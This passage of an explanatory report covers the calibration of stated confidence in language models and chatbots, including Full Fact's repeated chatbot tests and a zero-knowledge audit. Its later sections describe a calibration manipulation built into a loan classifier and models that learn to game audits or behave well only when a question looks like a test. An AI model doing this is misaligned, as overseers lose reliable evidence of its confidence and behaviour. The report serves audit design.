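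Stated confidence can also be informative on problems at the edge of what models can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each, which had to be at least 50%. They excluded 13 after an audit and asked it to resolve the other 87. The stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714. Because the model chose the problems itself, the result doesn't show how well it can identify problems that are beyond it.

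*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source. The newer models' verdicts agreed better with their stated confidence. This makes their confidence more coherent, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are correct.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

People seldom ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they judge its confidence by how it words the answer. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) examines answers of this kind. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

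The charity scored answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty. For the first report, the staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

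Leaving out a caveat is a form of overconfidence that no test of stated percentages would detect. Full Fact doesn't calculate a calibration score, and 22 questions would be too few for a reliable one. Its method is useful for an audit because the staff keep asking questions. A provider can change a chatbot's model, hidden instructions or search tool without telling anyone, and a one-off test before release can't detect later changes.

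### Audits that outsiders can verify

An outside auditor who relies on the provider's own measurements has to trust that the provider tested the model it actually uses. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that would remove this need for trust, designed to catch the kind of manipulation they built into the loan classifier. Their training pushed the probability of the correct prediction towards 60% for the targeted applicants, low enough to count as uncertain but high enough to remain the top choice. Overall ECE rose from 0.009 to 0.029, which an auditor might accept, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.114 in the confidence range where the targeted applicants ended up. The proposed audit therefore limits the gap in every confidence range instead of the average gap.

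The audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. It has four steps:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights, which works like sealing them in an envelope.
2. The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes.
3. The provider proves that each confidence figure came from running the sealed model on the auditor's case.
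4. The proof sorts the figures into ranges and reveals only whether every gap is below the limit.

The provider can't invent the figures, even though the auditor never sees the weights. The calibration test is necessary because a manipulated model can also pass a proof that it ran correctly. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can always extend a simple network so that its scores shift only for a chosen region of inputs.

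On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per loan application. An image classifier would need an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, so a test with 1,000 images would take almost four days. Language models are much larger and run once for every token, which probably makes the method impractical for them now. The proof would also have to cover the instructions the provider adds to each conversation, since these can change stated confidence even when the weights stay the same.

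The cryptography can't make up for a poor choice of test cases. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed more of the targeted group from the auditor's data. Models are also often badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit doesn't prove manipulation.

### When the audit becomes a training target

Once an audit is public, developers can train their models to pass it. A model might memorise the questions or learn to state sensible confidence figures only in the format the audit uses. Its score would then improve while its stated confidence in ordinary use stayed just as unreliable.

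ConfidenceBench keeps its questions private, which helps, but only for a while. Testing the models required sending the questions through the companies' own services, so each provider has received them, although without the answers. Auditors can publish the procedure and replace the questions regularly. This costs more, and having to find new cases on unusual topics makes it harder still.

Training a model to pass an audit can be fine if the audit uses a proper scoring rule on new questions from a wide range of topics, because the most dependable way to pass is then to state accurate confidence, which is what users want. It is riskiest when the target is narrow, such as ECE on one familiar test, because a model can score well by stating its average accuracy on that test as its confidence in every answer.

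It also makes sense for developers to keep some versions of each check out of training and use them only for measurement. If they reward a model for agreeing with an internal probe, later agreement with that probe is no longer independent evidence, because training may have changed the activity the probe measures. The same applies to checks that use swapped answers or consistent errors.

Højmark and colleagues found that a model in late stages of training can follow what its grader rewards. Such a model could still behave well whenever a question looks like a test. An auditor can look for this by asking the same questions in two settings, one that suggests the answers will be checked against the truth and one that suggests a reader who likes assertive answers. The model's stated confidence should be the same in both. Outsiders need only the model's replies to run this comparison, but they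 can't find out whether the developer has already trained the model on it.
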